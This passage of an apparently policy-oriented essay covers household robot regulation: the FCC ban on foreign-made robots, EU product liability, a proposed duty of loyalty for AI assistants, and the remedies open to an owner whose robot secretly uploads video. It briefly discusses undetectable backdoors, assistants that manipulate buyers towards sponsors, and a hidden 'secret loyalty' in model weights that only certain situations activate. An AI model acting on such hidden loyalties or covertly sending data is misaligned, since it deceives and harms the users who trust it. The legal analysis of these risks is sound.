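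According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65 percent of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. A US-made robot with $10,000 of components, $7,000 of them American, would therefore count as domestic in 2028 and foreign in 2029, even if its software didn't change.

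The ban does not affect robots already in people's homes, and shops can continue to sell models that the FCC authorised earlier. Under existing FCC rules, the ban would have prevented makers from modifying these robots, even to install a security patch, so on the same day the FCC issued a waiver, valid until at least 1 January 2029, for software updates meant to protect consumers.

A maker can also ask the Department of War for an exemption. It must supply details of its ownership, components, software and firmware, along with a plan to move production to the United States. The department can therefore learn things about a robot that the robot's owner cannot. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists Matic's robotic floor cleaner among the exempted products, which also include mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna. National Law Review suggests that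 the approval process is closer to a manufacturing commitment than a purely technical audit.

### Should regulators judge a robot by its country or by inspection?

The best argument for judging makers by country is that inspection cannot rule out what a maker might do later. A single update can make an inspector's findings obsolete, and some backdoors are provably undetectable. A government can also give an honest company a secret order after its robot has passed every test. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and laboratory tests cannot show whether Unitree will receive such an order.

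But the FCC's test doesn't measure this risk well. A robot assembled in Texas from mostly American parts could pass even if engineers in Shenzhen wrote its software and ran its servers, unless another entry on the list covered the company, while a Swedish mower would need an exemption. Makers can also lie about origin. In July 2026 the FCC moved to revoke a drone company's authorisations because the firm named as its Texas assembler denied doing any work for it.

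In June 2026, lawmakers introduced the GUARD Act, which would have national security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries (The Washington Times, 2026). This review could combine the two approaches if it covered the robots' software as well as their origin.

Inspection finds faults that people can repair. The government relied on inspection in its own case for the ban, citing the exposure of thousands of household robots in early 2026 and the Unitree flaw that Makris and Finisterre disclosed in 2025. Researchers found such problems by examining the products, and they found a similar one at SharkNinja, an American company. Inspection also leaves buyers with more choice than a ban does. According to Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*, Chinese companies made nearly 90 percent of the humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, and American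 founders say they can hardly get enough domestic parts to meet the 65 percent threshold.

For an ordinary household, inspection seems a better basis for judging a robot than its country of origin, since the known failures came mainly from weak passwords and missing permission checks. The case for judging by country is much stronger for a robot in a general's home, because a foreign government would have good reason to use its power over the maker. A European general could reasonably apply the same argument to an American robot.

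### Holding makers liable

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software and AI systems as products and imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that a maker can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update, and that it is no less liable if a hacker exploited the flaw.

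If a backdoor made a robot drop a hot pan on its owner, the directive wouldn't require the owner to establish whether the maker, a supplier or a stranger had planted it, which is the hardest question about intention. The owner would still have to connect the injury to a defect, which could be very difficult with a learned controller. However, if the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective, and the maker then has to prove otherwise.

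The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover an invasion of privacy by itself, so an owner whose video leaked without causing any of these harms would have to rely on the GDPR. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover lost money either. This would exclude a claim over an assistant that overpaid for groceries.

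Products placed on the market before the deadline remain under the 1985 rules. National laws may also arrive late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. A separate proposal on liability for AI might have filled some of the gaps, but the European Commission withdrew it, and members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving it. Italy has gone further since 30 September 2026 by letting people harmed by an AI system use special disclosure rules and a presumption that the system caused the harm.

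In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI as products under Britain's strict liability rules. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027. In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and a maker that displayed the Cyber Trust Mark could still be sued.

### A legal duty of loyalty

A maker can meet every security requirement and still sell an assistant that favors its sponsors over its users. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, proposes that companies should not use people's data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Jack Balkin of Yale had earlier compared such companies to doctors and lawyers, who owe special duties to their patients and clients. The Data Care Act, which Senator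 Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018, would impose a duty of loyalty on online services, but Congress has not passed it.

Under such a duty, an assistant could not recommend a more expensive detergent because the assistant's maker earned a commission, or choose its questions to steer a buyer towards a sponsor's vacuum cleaner. The AI Act's ban on manipulation is much narrower. It applies only to techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it is very unlikely to cover a buyer paying two euros too much for detergent.

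Lawmakers would have to decide whether a maker could avoid the duty by disclosing its commissions. Lawyers can sometimes act despite a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent. But Salvi and colleagues found that labels and warnings did not significantly help the book buyers in their study, so a notice in the settings would be weak protection.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), object that company directors already owe duties to shareholders. A company that depends on advertising would struggle to be loyal to both its shareholders and its users. Legislators could put users' interests first, much as safety laws limit what directors may do for profit, but some companies would then have to change how they make money.

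A breach of duty might be easier to prove than a bad intention. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), Britain's highest court ordered a solicitor and his associate to give up profits they had made using information obtained while acting for a trust. They had acted honestly, and the trust had profited too, but they had not obtained proper consent. If courts applied the same strict rule to assistants, a customer would need to show that the maker had profited from an undisclosed conflict of interest, but not what its engineers had intended.

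The evidence could come from payment records, old system prompts and a matched-pair test showing that the assistant favoured the sponsor. A company could delete its prompts, so the law might require it to keep them and let courts presume a breach if they were missing. A secret loyalty in the weights would still be hard to prove, because it could exist without any payment from a sponsor and a test might never create the situation that activates it.

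### A robot that sends video to an undisclosed server

Suppose an owner records a robot's network traffic, covers its cameras as a test, and concludes that the robot probably sends video every evening to a server its maker has never mentioned.

An owner in the EU can use the GDPR to ask the maker for a copy of their personal data and an explanation of why it is processed, and the maker must normally answer within a month. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can generally insist on the names of those who received their data, not just a category such as "service providers". A Data Act request could add the robot's own records of when it was active. The owner could not demand the source code. If the maker denied that any video existed, the owner could take the network recording to the national data protection authority and could also sue for compensation, including for distress.

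An American owner's rights vary by state. In California, people can ask larger companies for the personal information they hold and the categories of third parties that received it, but those categories might not identify the server's operator. The owner could also search the robot's firmware, under the copyright exemption, for the program that sends the video. A lawsuit could reveal much more, because American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other, possibly including emails and source code. But the owner would first need a claim strong enough to survive an early attempt to dismiss it, and the robot's terms of sale might require private arbitration instead.

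A regulator could get more information than either owner without waiting for a lawsuit. A European data protection authority can order the maker to provide information and inspect its premises and equipment. It could demand the contract with the server's operator, the settings that contain the address and the records of who watched the videos. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony when it suspects that a company has deceived consumers. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle FTC claims, including one that it let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. The FCC's ban would not help this owner because it doesn't apply to robots people have already bought.

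The documents might show that the server belonged to a supplier of camera software and that nobody at the maker had noticed the uploads. Or they might show that the supplier paid the maker for every hour of video, which would be strong evidence of whose interests the robot served. If the server was in a country that refused to cooperate, the regulator might learn who had rented it but not what they had done with the video.
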